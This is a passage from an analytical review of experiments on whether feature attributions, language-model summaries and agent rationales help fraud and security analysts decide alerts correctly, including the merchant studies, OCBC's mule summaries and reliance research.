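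The second line can still persuade an analyst who never clicks the link. "Device first seen today" is more convincing than "+0.3", and someone in a hurry may decline the payment because of it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions over-reliance particularly where explanations seemed highly reassuring or people were short of time. The link has to open the relevant part of the history quickly, or busy analysts will treat the claim as proof.

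### Good reasons for wrong verdicts

A faithful explanation accurately describes how a model reached its output, but that output can still be wrong. Fok and Weld call this problem "plausible but wrong". If the headphones customer has just moved house and bought a phone, an explanation can accurately list the new address and device as reasons for the score even though the payment is legitimate.

Conversely, an alert can be right for the wrong reason. For example, a thief uses a stolen card, and the alert gives a new device as the reason when the phone has only had a software update. The analyst disproves the reason, dismisses the alert and misses the fraud. Disproving one reason should lower the analyst's confidence in the alert, but they still have to judge the payment on the remaining evidence.

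An explanation can also be useful even if it misdescribes the model. Suppose the model flagged the order mainly for its value and time of day, and a separate search found that the cardholder had reported the card stolen that morning. Showing the theft report as the reason for the alert would be unfaithful, but it would help the analyst far more than the model's real reasons. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than faithfulness. An engineer looking for faults in the model does need a faithful explanation, so the screen should label the theft report as a separate check.

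Explanations of how a system works in general may be useful in training, even though they don't show whether the system is right in a particular case. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who received an explanation of an AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability and at deciding when to hand a task to the AI.

### A test for whether to show an explanation

An operator can apply these questions to a sample of past alerts with known outcomes:

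1. Can an analyst confirm or refute the claim using a record that does not come from the model?
2. Is that check much quicker than reviewing the payment without the explanation?
3. Does the claim add anything to what analysts already notice? Watching a few of them work without explanations will show what they miss.
4. Is the claim true much more often for frauds than for false alerts?
5. In a trial, do analysts who see the explanation reject more false alerts without also rejecting more correct ones?

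"Unusual device: +0.3" fails the first question. The login link passes it, and the operator can answer the next three questions about the link from timings, observation and past cases. If the link fails any of them, the operator can leave it off the alert without running a trial.

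## Testing feature-based explanations with fraud analysts

Two linked experiments tested whether feature attributions help professional fraud analysts judge payments. Both used real payments from the online merchant described earlier, the fraud model it had deployed, and the same three analysts, who already knew the review software. Explanations did not reliably improve decisions in either experiment beyond what the analysts achieved with the model's score.

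Both experiments compared SHAP and LIME with a third method, TreeInterpreter. The merchant's model is a variant of a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. TreeInterpreter follows a payment down each tree and credits each feature with the changes in score at the steps that use it. The analysts saw each method's explanation as a list of six features in red or green.

### The first experiment

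Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 payments from those the merchant sends to people because the model's scores are uncertain, and made sure that half were fraudulent. The analysts had to approve or decline each payment. They first saw only its details and history, then the model's score as well, and finally the score with an explanation.

| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
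|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

Adding the score made decisions 15 seconds faster on average, but accuracy fell to 51.0%, about what guessing would achieve. If the score made no difference to accuracy, a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). Many researchers require 5% or less, but Jesus and colleagues counted the fall as significant because they set the limit at 10%. They considered missing a real effect as serious as reporting a false one.

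Accuracy was low in every condition mainly because the analysts approved too many payments. When they saw only the data, they declined about 26% of payments, although half were fraudulent. In the second experiment, where 15% were fraudulent, they declined 22%. They probably expected the fraud rate they knew from their daily work, so the balanced sample made them look less skilled than they were.

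Accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with explanations than with the score alone. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues mistakenly write that explanations led to a statistically significant increase in accuracy in the first experiment. Jesus and colleagues report that the improvement over the score alone was not significant. Their abstract may have caused the confusion, because it mentions the improvement without the test result. They had planned the third stage to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 5 to 9 points.

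### Percent dollar regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues made the second experiment more like the analysts' real work. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the usual rate in the review band, and analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague. The experiment had seven conditions, each with 500 new payments. Two conditions used placebo explanations, which had the same format as the real ones but didn't describe the model's reasons.

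The researchers also changed the main measure of success. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, whereas the merchant loses more from a missed fraud than from a needless decline, and more from a large payment than from a small one. Percent dollar regret is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring:

percent dollar regret = [(β + δλ) × value of legitimate payments declined + a × value of frauds approved] ÷ [(1 + λ) × value of all legitimate payments]

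These values are the ones used earlier for the merchant's costs. A wrong decline has a β = 0.5 chance of losing the sale and a δ = 0.1 chance of losing the customer. The customer's future business is worth λ = 3 times the payment, and a missed fraud costs a = 3 times the payment.

Approving a legitimate $100 payment is worth $400 to the merchant, $100 now and $300 in future business. Declining it costs $80, which is 50% of $100 plus 10% of $300. If the payment is fraudulent, approving it costs $300 and declining it brings in nothing. A fraudulent payment adds nothing to the possible revenue, so the percentage only makes sense for a batch that includes legitimate payments.

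The paper gives the weight for a missed fraud as α = −3, while the formula above uses a = +3. The minus sign is correct when α stands for revenue, because approving a $100 fraud reduces revenue by $300. But the paper's printed formula adds α to the losses, so a value of −3 would make every missed fraud reduce regret. The published results are consistent with +3, so the problem seems to be in the notation, not the calculations.

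Some of these values are little better than guesses. In the merchant's data, customers returned 2.3 times in a year, which Amarasinghe and colleagues extended to a λ of 3 over several years. They set β at even odds because they could not tell from the data how many declined customers paid another way, and they based the cost of a missed fraud on talks with the analysts. They then recalculated regret with other values, including missed frauds that cost one to six times the payment, and found no significant difference between conditions with any combination.

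### Why accuracy rose while regret barely moved

| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Legitimate payments declined | Escalated | Average time | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
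| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

The score significantly raised accuracy, from 76.6% to 82.2%, but regret fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%. To see why, suppose analysts review 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, and make errors at the rates in the first two rows.

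| | Data only | Data and score |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate payments declined, at $80 each | 15.9, costing $1,272 | 10.2, costing $816 |
| Frauds approved, at $300 each | 7.7, costing $2,313 | 7.6, costing $2,282 |
| Total errors | 23.6 | 17.8 |
| Regret, out of $34,000 | 10.5% | 9.1% |

The score prevents about six errors, nearly all of them needless declines, which saves less than $500. If it had helped analysts catch six more frauds instead, accuracy would have risen by the same amount, but the merchant would have saved $1,800 and regret would have halved to about 5%.

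An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any condition of the experiment, but would have a regret of 13.2% in the example.

The score may still have had financial value, even though regret changed little. In a later reanalysis of the experiment, the 90% confidence interval for regret with the score ran from about 7% to 11%. Savings of one or two percentage points would matter to a large merchant, but the experiment was too small to detect them.

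### Where the time went

The score cut the average time per payment from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds. These figures include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment, to represent the senior colleague's work. With data alone, the analysts escalated 5.9% of payments, which added about 35 seconds to the average. With the score, they escalated 2.2%, which added about 13 seconds. So about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations, and the analysts' own time fell only from about 44 to 38 seconds.

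Explanations again slowed the process, by 16 seconds with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. The 6-second increase with LIME was not significant. Without the escalation penalty, analysts spent about 42 to 49 seconds on each payment with a real explanation and 49 to 53 seconds with a placebo. They seem to have spent the extra time reading the list, whether it was real or a placebo.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they had carefully double-checked the explanations, while another had stopped using them when they made no sense. The researchers suspect that at least some of this checking was more thorough than analysts would have time for in live work. If so, both the slowdown and any benefit from checking would be smaller in practice.

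### What the placebos showed

The random placebo listed features chosen at random from those the model used. The irrelevant placebo listed true but useless facts, such as the last two digits of the card number or the second at which the customer paid. In both cases, Amarasinghe and colleagues also picked red or green at random. They mixed the two kinds so that analysts would not see a long run of absurd explanations and change how they worked.

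Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% for the real methods. These two placebos help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the possibility that seeing any list makes analysts look more carefully. The real explanations produced no gain in this experiment, and the placebo results suggest that their content did little for decisions.

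The analysts could nevertheless tell good explanations from bad ones. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With the placebos, they were about as confident as with the score alone. They also rated the information on the screen much worse with the placebos than with no explanation, although the data and score were the same. But they did not escalate more payments or make noticeably worse decisions when they felt less confident.

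Analysts caught about 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations, which hints that the explanations did harm. But each condition included only about 75 frauds, so a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found no significant change. The results also provide no evidence that explanations help analysts find fraud.

### Fixed order, practice and three analysts

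With only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues could not give different analysts different versions of the screen. They assigned payments to conditions at random, but all three analysts worked through the conditions in the same order, so any change over time could look like an effect of the information on the screen. The share of payments that analysts approved rose from 72% with data alone to 81% with the score and 86% with the placebos, which came last. Explanations may have made the analysts more lenient, or the analysts may have drifted towards approving more as the weeks went by. Such a drift could also explain why they caught a lower share of frauds.

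Practice also complicates the results on time and confidence. It could account for some of the six seconds that analysts saved on their own work when they got the score. But analysts slowed down when they got explanations, even though those conditions came later, when practice should have made them faster. The slowdown is therefore one of the more believable results, and the true effect may be larger than measured. SHAP was the first explanation analysts saw and raised their confidence least, which would fit with confidence growing with practice. But confidence fell again with the placebos, so practice doesn't fully explain the changes in confidence.

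Testing 500 payments per condition gives a fair picture of how these three analysts performed. One was much faster than the others, but after adjusting for such differences, the researchers still found that the score saved time and that SHAP and TreeInterpreter added time. The adjustment cannot show whether other analysts would respond in the same way. These three were the only analysts available for this merchant's system, so a trial with more analysts would have needed another setting.

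The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions. They told the researchers that in their normal work they regularly learn which cases they got wrong. With such feedback, they might have learned when to trust an explanation, but neither experiment tested this.

The two experiments conflict most over the score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate in the first experiment may be responsible. The mix of cases alone cannot explain the conflict, because with the first experiment's error rates and 15% fraud, accuracy would still be lower with the score (72%) than without it (77%). Either the analysts used the score differently, or chance produced at least one of the results. Chance is a serious possibility because the first experiment had only about 100 legitimate payments in each of its first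 two conditions.

### Similar explanations for true and false alerts

Attributions may do so little partly because they can look much the same whether or not an alert is correct. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, the manuscript on public card data mentioned earlier, measured how concentrated SHAP explanations were by calculating the share of all contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs, that came from the three largest. In the invented list for the $480 camera, the three largest lines make up 283 of the 413 points on the screen, or 69%. In the real data, the average was about 54% for true alerts and 55% for false ones.

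Some similarity is inevitable, because SHAP's contributions have to account for a high score whether or not the payment is fraudulent. If the camera order turned out to be legitimate, its list would be the same.

The concentration measure does not account for which features an explanation names. Two equally concentrated explanations can name different features, and an analyst might know from experience that one set usually indicates legitimate activity. To test this, an operator would have to compare how often each feature appears in true and false alerts.

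### Simulated analysts

Experiments with professionals are expensive, so researchers have looked for a way to discard weak explanations first. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the analysts in the second experiment with machine-learning models. Each simulated analyst received the payment data, the score and, in three of the four versions, an explanation. The researchers trained each model to predict fraud on 1,000 payments and tested it on 500 others, matched as closely as possible to those the real analysts had seen. If an explanation contains useful information that the data and score don't already make clear, the model should predict fraud better with the explanation than without it.

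| Information shown | Regret, deployed model alone | Regret, simulated analyst | Regret, real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| With SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation gave a significant improvement over the score alone, for simulated or real analysts. (The 9.2% differs from the published 8.9%, perhaps because the researchers prepared the data differently.) Martin and colleagues take this match between simulated and real results as initial evidence that simulations can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. This evidence is fairly weak because the confidence intervals are wide and a simulation that could never detect a difference would have matched just as well. On individual payments, the simulated analysts predicted the real analysts' decisions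 no better than the original fraud score did.

The column for the deployed model also helps explain why LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret in the second experiment. The model did not use the explanations, so its regret can differ between rows only because the payments differ. It also did worst on the payments in the LIME condition. That batch probably had more potential for expensive mistakes, so LIME may not have caused the high regret.

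Martin and colleagues then removed the payment data and left only the score and the six-line explanation. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter and rose slightly with SHAP, from 8.1% to 9.7%, but it rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. A short TreeInterpreter or SHAP list may therefore keep most of the information a model needs to spot fraud. Analysts might save time by reading only that list, but the researchers did not test this on people.

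In interviews, the three analysts rated how important each feature was to particular reasons for calling a payment fraudulent or legitimate, on a scale from 0 to 4. Features in the explanations averaged about 2.1 for reasons to suspect fraud and 1.2 for reasons to clear a payment. When nothing looked wrong, analysts considered all the features about equally important. A list of six features may therefore be better suited to finding fraud than to clearing false alerts, which analysts do most of the time.

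A simulated analyst also cannot get tired, skip the list or accept a verdict because the reasons sound convincing. It can show whether an explanation contains information, but not whether a wrong explanation will persuade people.

### Other tests of explanations for alerts

The results from the merchant agree with an earlier study by a different group. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked people to judge whether a model's alerts were correct, with and without SHAP explanations. SHAP affected how participants reasoned, but the researchers found no significant difference in performance. The model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

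*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), a later paper by the same three researchers, proposed showing analysts the most similar past cases along with their true outcomes. If most of those cases were legitimate, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert, which a list of contributions to the score doesn't provide. Fraud analysts at a large Dutch bank found the method useful and easy to use. The analysts at the merchant also gave favourable ratings to explanations that did not improve their decisions, so this method still needs to be tested for whether it makes analysts more accurate.

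The closest thing to a recent replication is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which comes from some of the researchers behind the two merchant experiments, several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. The study collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a real set of card payments and four public datasets on health, credit and income. Each participant reviewed cases with different explanations or none, in a randomised design that avoided the fixed order of the earlier studies.

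The researchers compared eight versions of the method behind SHAP, which differ in the value they give a feature before it becomes known. One version uses zero, another uses the average, and others take values from different cases. These choices can change which features rank highest.

None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy. For someone who is right 80% of the time without an explanation, the estimated accuracy with one ranges from about 75% to 83%. A small benefit is still possible, but there is no sign of a large one. Three versions clearly raised confidence, increasing the odds of a higher rating by around 50%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Their results are consistent with that risk but don't establish it, because accuracy did not fall and people can feel more confident without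 following the system more often.

The study also supports the concern about practice in the earlier experiments. Participants became considerably faster as they reviewed more cases, but no more accurate. Analysts who have used a system for years would have less to learn, so practice probably had a smaller effect at the merchant.

Common technical tests of explanations were a poor guide to what people thought of them. For example, participants were less confident with explanations that concentrated on a few features, which designers often assume are easier to understand. The study is a limited test of fraud work because most participants were not fraud analysts and the main results combine all five datasets. Gonzalez and Amo have planned another experiment on fraud detection that varies accuracy and explanations separately, but it will measure trust in the system, which may not match the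 quality of decisions.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) reports a much more favourable result from security work. It tested an assistant that directs people to the relevant features of a security alert. Accuracy was 86.5% with the assistant, compared with 65.4% without it, and the share of people who recognised the false alerts was 53.8%, compared with zero. For fraud teams, guiding people to the right data may work better than listing contributions to a score.

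However, the percentages imply that only 13 people took part and that each judged one false alert per condition. The gain on false alerts is therefore seven correct answers, and one easier case could have produced it. With a second version of the assistant, which participants used last, overall accuracy fell back to 65.4%, and again nobody recognised the false alert. The researchers attribute this partly to the order of the conditions, which could also have affected the favourable result.

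## Using language models to explain and investigate alerts

Lists of feature contributions take effort to read and did little to help the merchant's analysts. Some banks and security teams now use language models to make alerts easier to handle. A language model can put a classifier's attributions into words without changing the score or the alert. It can also act as an agent that looks up records about a case and gives its own verdict with written reasons. OCBC's money-mule system uses a language model only to write summaries, while Microsoft's phishing agent, covered in a later section, investigates cases.

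A program can check a summary by comparing it with the attributions it describes. Checking an agent's verdict is harder, because someone has to find out whether the case was fraud.

### From score to summary at OCBC

OCBC's classifier scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, using 280 features of each customer's accounts and payments. One feature compares activity in the past week with activity in the past six months, and another counts the people who have sent the customer money. The bank trained the classifier on customers whose funds the police had ordered seized and on cases its own investigators had decided. Analysts can investigate about 100 cases a week, so the system raises an alert only for scores of at least 0.8.

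For each alert, the language model receives the score, the ten largest SHAP contributions, each feature's value and meaning, and typical values for comparison. Its instructions are to list red flags in plain language, name the features behind each one, and avoid speculation. It runs on the bank's own hardware, so customer data never leaves the bank.

In early versions, analysts saw the score with a chart of SHAP contributions. They told Zhang and colleagues that the charts were slow to read and required them to know the feature definitions. The analysts preferred the summaries, which let them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. They also said the summaries drew attention to warning signs unrelated to payments. Some high-risk accounts had moved little money so far, and analysts could watch them for a few weeks instead of dismissing the alerts.

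### What OCBC's live results cannot show

Analysts confirmed 61% of alerts under the bank's old rules and 89% under the new system, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. The bank introduced the summaries at the same time as it replaced its rules with a classifier, so the classifier alone could account for the whole improvement. The new system had also been live for only a month, with three analysts and no control group.

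Another weakness of the precision measure is that an alert counts as correct when an analyst confirms it, and the analysts had read the summaries. A persuasive summary could lead an analyst to confirm a false alert, which would raise the measured precision. To separate the summaries' influence on analysts from the classifier's accuracy, the bank could keep the classifier fixed, show summaries for a random half of the alerts and charts for the rest, and compare the analysts' verdicts with later evidence such as police orders.

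The paper's volume figures don't all have the same basis. If 89% of 302 monthly alerts were correct, the system found about 269 mules a month, more than double the 129 implied by 61% of 211. But the 89% comes from four weeks in which analysts reviewed 100 cases a week, and 89% of those 400 cases would be 356 mules. Zhang and colleagues also report "60% incremental adverse detection" beyond existing reviews, but they don't state what the 60% is a share of, and neither calculation produces it. It may be the share of confirmed mules that no other process had found.

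### Errors in the summaries

Zhang and colleagues had three language models summarize 20 alerts, and independent evaluators scored the summaries from 1 to 5. The model the bank chose scored 4.20 for factual accuracy and 2.90 for completeness, while the least accurate model scored 2.55 for accuracy. Common errors included exaggerating SHAP values, sometimes tenfold, and misreading the ratio of money coming in to money going out. All 20 alerts involved confirmed mules, so the study didn't test how well the models summarize false alerts.

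An alert summary can present a harmless fact as suspicious. One published example states that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that someone may be exploiting established accounts. The classifier's most influential feature is the customer's age in days, so the customer may simply have been 32 years old. The analyst confirmed the alert as correct, so a summary can give a doubtful reason for a correct verdict.

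The direction of a feature's effect is easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues seem to misread it when they write that low account activity pushes SHAP values down and conclude that inactivity is a strong sign of a mule. In their chart, negative values mean lower risk.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured such errors on a larger scale. Five language models each explained unfavourable predictions for 400 loan applicants, employees, students and law school applicants, using the three largest SHAP contributions for each person. The models usually reported feature values correctly, but the share of features for which they correctly stated the direction of the effect ranged from 71% to 99%. The most expensive models did best, which matters for banks that host a smaller model themselves to protect customer data.

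In 86% of the errors about direction, a language model presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, when one small model explained predictions about which employees would leave, it described one to five years of work experience as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, although that experience counted in the employee's favour. When all three features were favourable, some models invented a problem and told students who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties.

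The same kind of error would be especially harmful in a false alert, because an analyst often needs the favourable features to clear the customer. In the SHAP list for the $480 camera order, four years as a customer lowered the score by 63 points. A summary that presented this as a warning sign would give the analyst a false reason to suspect the customer and hide evidence that the alert was wrong.

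Automatic checks can remove many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) used a language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from a summary, and a simple program to compare them with the SHAP table. If they differed, the writing model received a note naming the feature and the type of error, and revised the summary. With the best combination of models and instructions, summaries with a reported error fell from 30 in 100 to three in 100 after two revisions. More detailed advice on how to fix the errors left nine in 100.

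The starting summaries were the worst of four batches, which left more room for improvement. The checker also reported errors in some accurate summaries, and He and Martens did not look for errors it had missed. Even a perfect check would show only that the summary matched the SHAP list, which can look much the same for true and false alerts.

### When an agent gives its own verdict

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested whether an agent could improve on a classifier's decisions about simulated mobile-money payments. The agent used Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, and investigated 60 payments with uncertain classifier scores (between 0.2 and 0.8), half of which were fraudulent. For each payment, the agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score with its five largest SHAP contributions, the connections between accounts, and the payment's similarity to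 known frauds and legitimate payments. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give reasons.

The agent was right on 39 of 60 payments (65.0%). A simple rule that called a payment fraudulent if its score was at least 0.5 was right on 43 (71.7%). The two disagreed on eight payments, and the agent was wrong on six of them. It gave coherent reasons each time and never chose to escalate.

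In one of these cases, an account sent a fraudulent payment of 411,566.70 to another account that had started with a zero balance and had received money from nine senders. The classifier's score was 0.677. The agent described the score as the strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious, but it answered "not fraud" because the payment was closer to a known legitimate payment (a distance of 0.014) than to any known fraud (0.072).

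The agent gave this kind of reason in all eight disagreements. Legitimate payments far outnumber frauds in the data, so if the reference examples had a similar imbalance, even a fraudulent payment would often have a legitimate one nearby. An analyst reading the rationale would see two precise distances but might not realise that comparing them was misleading.

These results do not establish that the agent was worse than the classifier. If each were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. The study also used synthetic data and only one run of one model. It had no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether the agent's reasons would have misled analysts or whether the evidence it collected would have saved them time.

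Comparing the agent's verdicts with the classifier's can still help decide which payments need human review. If an operator sent all eight disagreements to an analyst, the analyst could correct the six that the agent got wrong. But the agent and the classifier agreed on the other 52 payments and were both wrong on 15 of them. Their agreement was weak evidence that a verdict was right because, as Sharma points out, all the agent's tools drew on the same classifier and data.

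An agent is more useful when it can find evidence the original alert did not use. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes an agent that searches computer logs for evidence about an alert. The paper reports that language models using this method recognised an average of 93% of malicious cases, and that the method did better than a deliberately simple alternative. This average measures recall, so it does not show how many harmless alerts the agent would escalate. The researchers recommend accepting more "uncertain" verdicts if this reduces wrong ones, since analysts can review the uncertain cases.

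An agent's reasons are also harder to check than a summary of SHAP values, because no table shows what drove its verdict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own decisions helped others predict what the models would do in similar cases. The explanations often helped, but about 7% of those from leading models and 15% of those from small ones led every predictor to the wrong answer.

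### Explanation styles for security analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI system's advice on security alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
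|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence, with an optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Written rationales were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. People did better when they could see what would change the verdict, or when they saw a confidence display first and could choose to open a rationale. Those two styles did not differ significantly.

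The study is weak evidence for choosing an explanation style. It did not test the AI's advice without an explanation, so all four styles could have been worse than none. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not report how often the advice was wrong. The paper's "trust calibration" column is only a trust rating and does not measure whether people trusted the right advice.

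The reported statistics are also surprisingly strong for so few judgements. If the judgements varied independently, the accuracy figures in the table would give a test statistic (F) of about 3, which is borderline evidence of a difference, but the paper reports 18.4. That could happen only if participants' scores varied much less than they normally would by chance.

### Fluent reasons, sources and contradictions

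Larger experiments have tested how explanations affect people who cannot easily tell whether a language model is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

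| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People agreed with many wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

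Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one about Brazil, the answer was "yes" but the population figures in the explanation worked out to about half. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, people agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions deliberately, so differences between the questions could explain part of this gap.

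The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, although people who check sources may also be more careful in other ways.

Links can make people trust an answer more even if they don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even if the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), which used a representative US sample, also found in an experiment that links increased trust even when they were wrong or invented. Experts may also trust cited answers too much. *Large language models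 improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that doctors became more accurate with a system that cited medical evidence, but also followed some of its wrong advice. Every doctor saw citations, so the study cannot show how much the citations contributed to either effect.

People check evidence more often when it is easy to open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which participants could open each of two passages of evidence with one click. In that experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Fact-checking may encourage people to look at evidence, but the one-click access probably helped too.

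Detailed evidence doesn't help people who have no time to use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that matched each claim in an AI-written answer with evidence from research papers. With the tool, 26 researchers trusted the text less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited it in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated screen kept them from using the evidence properly.

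### Arguments on both sides

A written explanation can also include reasons to doubt the verdict. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Participants saw the answer either alone or alongside the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

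The table shows three of the five conditions. The last two columns apply the acceptance rates to the 2,390 alerts in the running example, of which 400 are correct.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Frauds stopped | Legitimate payments refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 242 | 1,079 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 296 | 1,154 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 271 | 933 |

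One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. When shown arguments for both sides, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. Analysts can look up a customer's records, so their rates would differ from those in the table.

These differences could be due to chance. Each condition had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven answers, and the main text reports no significance tests. Participants rated the one-sided arguments as helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation, compared with 72% for arguments on both sides. Yet the one-sided arguments also led them to accept the most wrong answers. OCBC's analysts may likewise prefer summaries that do not improve their decisions.

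Arguments against a verdict can mislead too. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings from people and found that AI-written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible they judged it, even on common-sense questions. A model told to argue against every alert could therefore persuade analysts to dismiss a correct one. Evidence both for and against an alert should come from records.

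One-sided rationales do not always cause over-reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw explanations written by a language model answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. The group with explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest rates of any group. A logic question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument, but the rationale for a fraud alert often depends on facts that are not on the screen.

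### Checking a written explanation before analysts see it

Suppose a language model writes this summary of the $480 camera order:

> This is likely an account takeover. The buyer is 2,100 km from home and is sending the order to a new address. Three payments failed in the past hour. The thief may have chosen a four-year-old account because it looks trustworthy.

The summary is easy to read and mentions four real features, but a comparison with the SHAP list reveals several problems.

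| Claim | What the list supports |
|---|---|
| The buyer is 2,100 km from home | The internet connection is 2,100 km from the billing address |
| Three payments failed | The card had three payment attempts, with no outcomes given |
| The account's age is suspicious | The account's age lowered the score by 63 points |
| No mention of the device | The customer had used it for earlier orders, which lowered the score by 29 points |

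Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, propose rules for money-laundering alerts that would prevent many such errors. Every important claim must point to a specific record, and the system must check amounts and dates. It must also list supporting, contradicting and missing evidence separately. A summary of the camera order in that form might read:

> The evidence for fraud is a new shipping address (order record), a connection 2,100 km from the billing address (connection log), and three payment attempts in an hour (payment log). The evidence against fraud is that the account holder has been a customer for four years (account record) and the device was used for earlier orders (device log). It is not known whether the customer is travelling or who lives at the new address.

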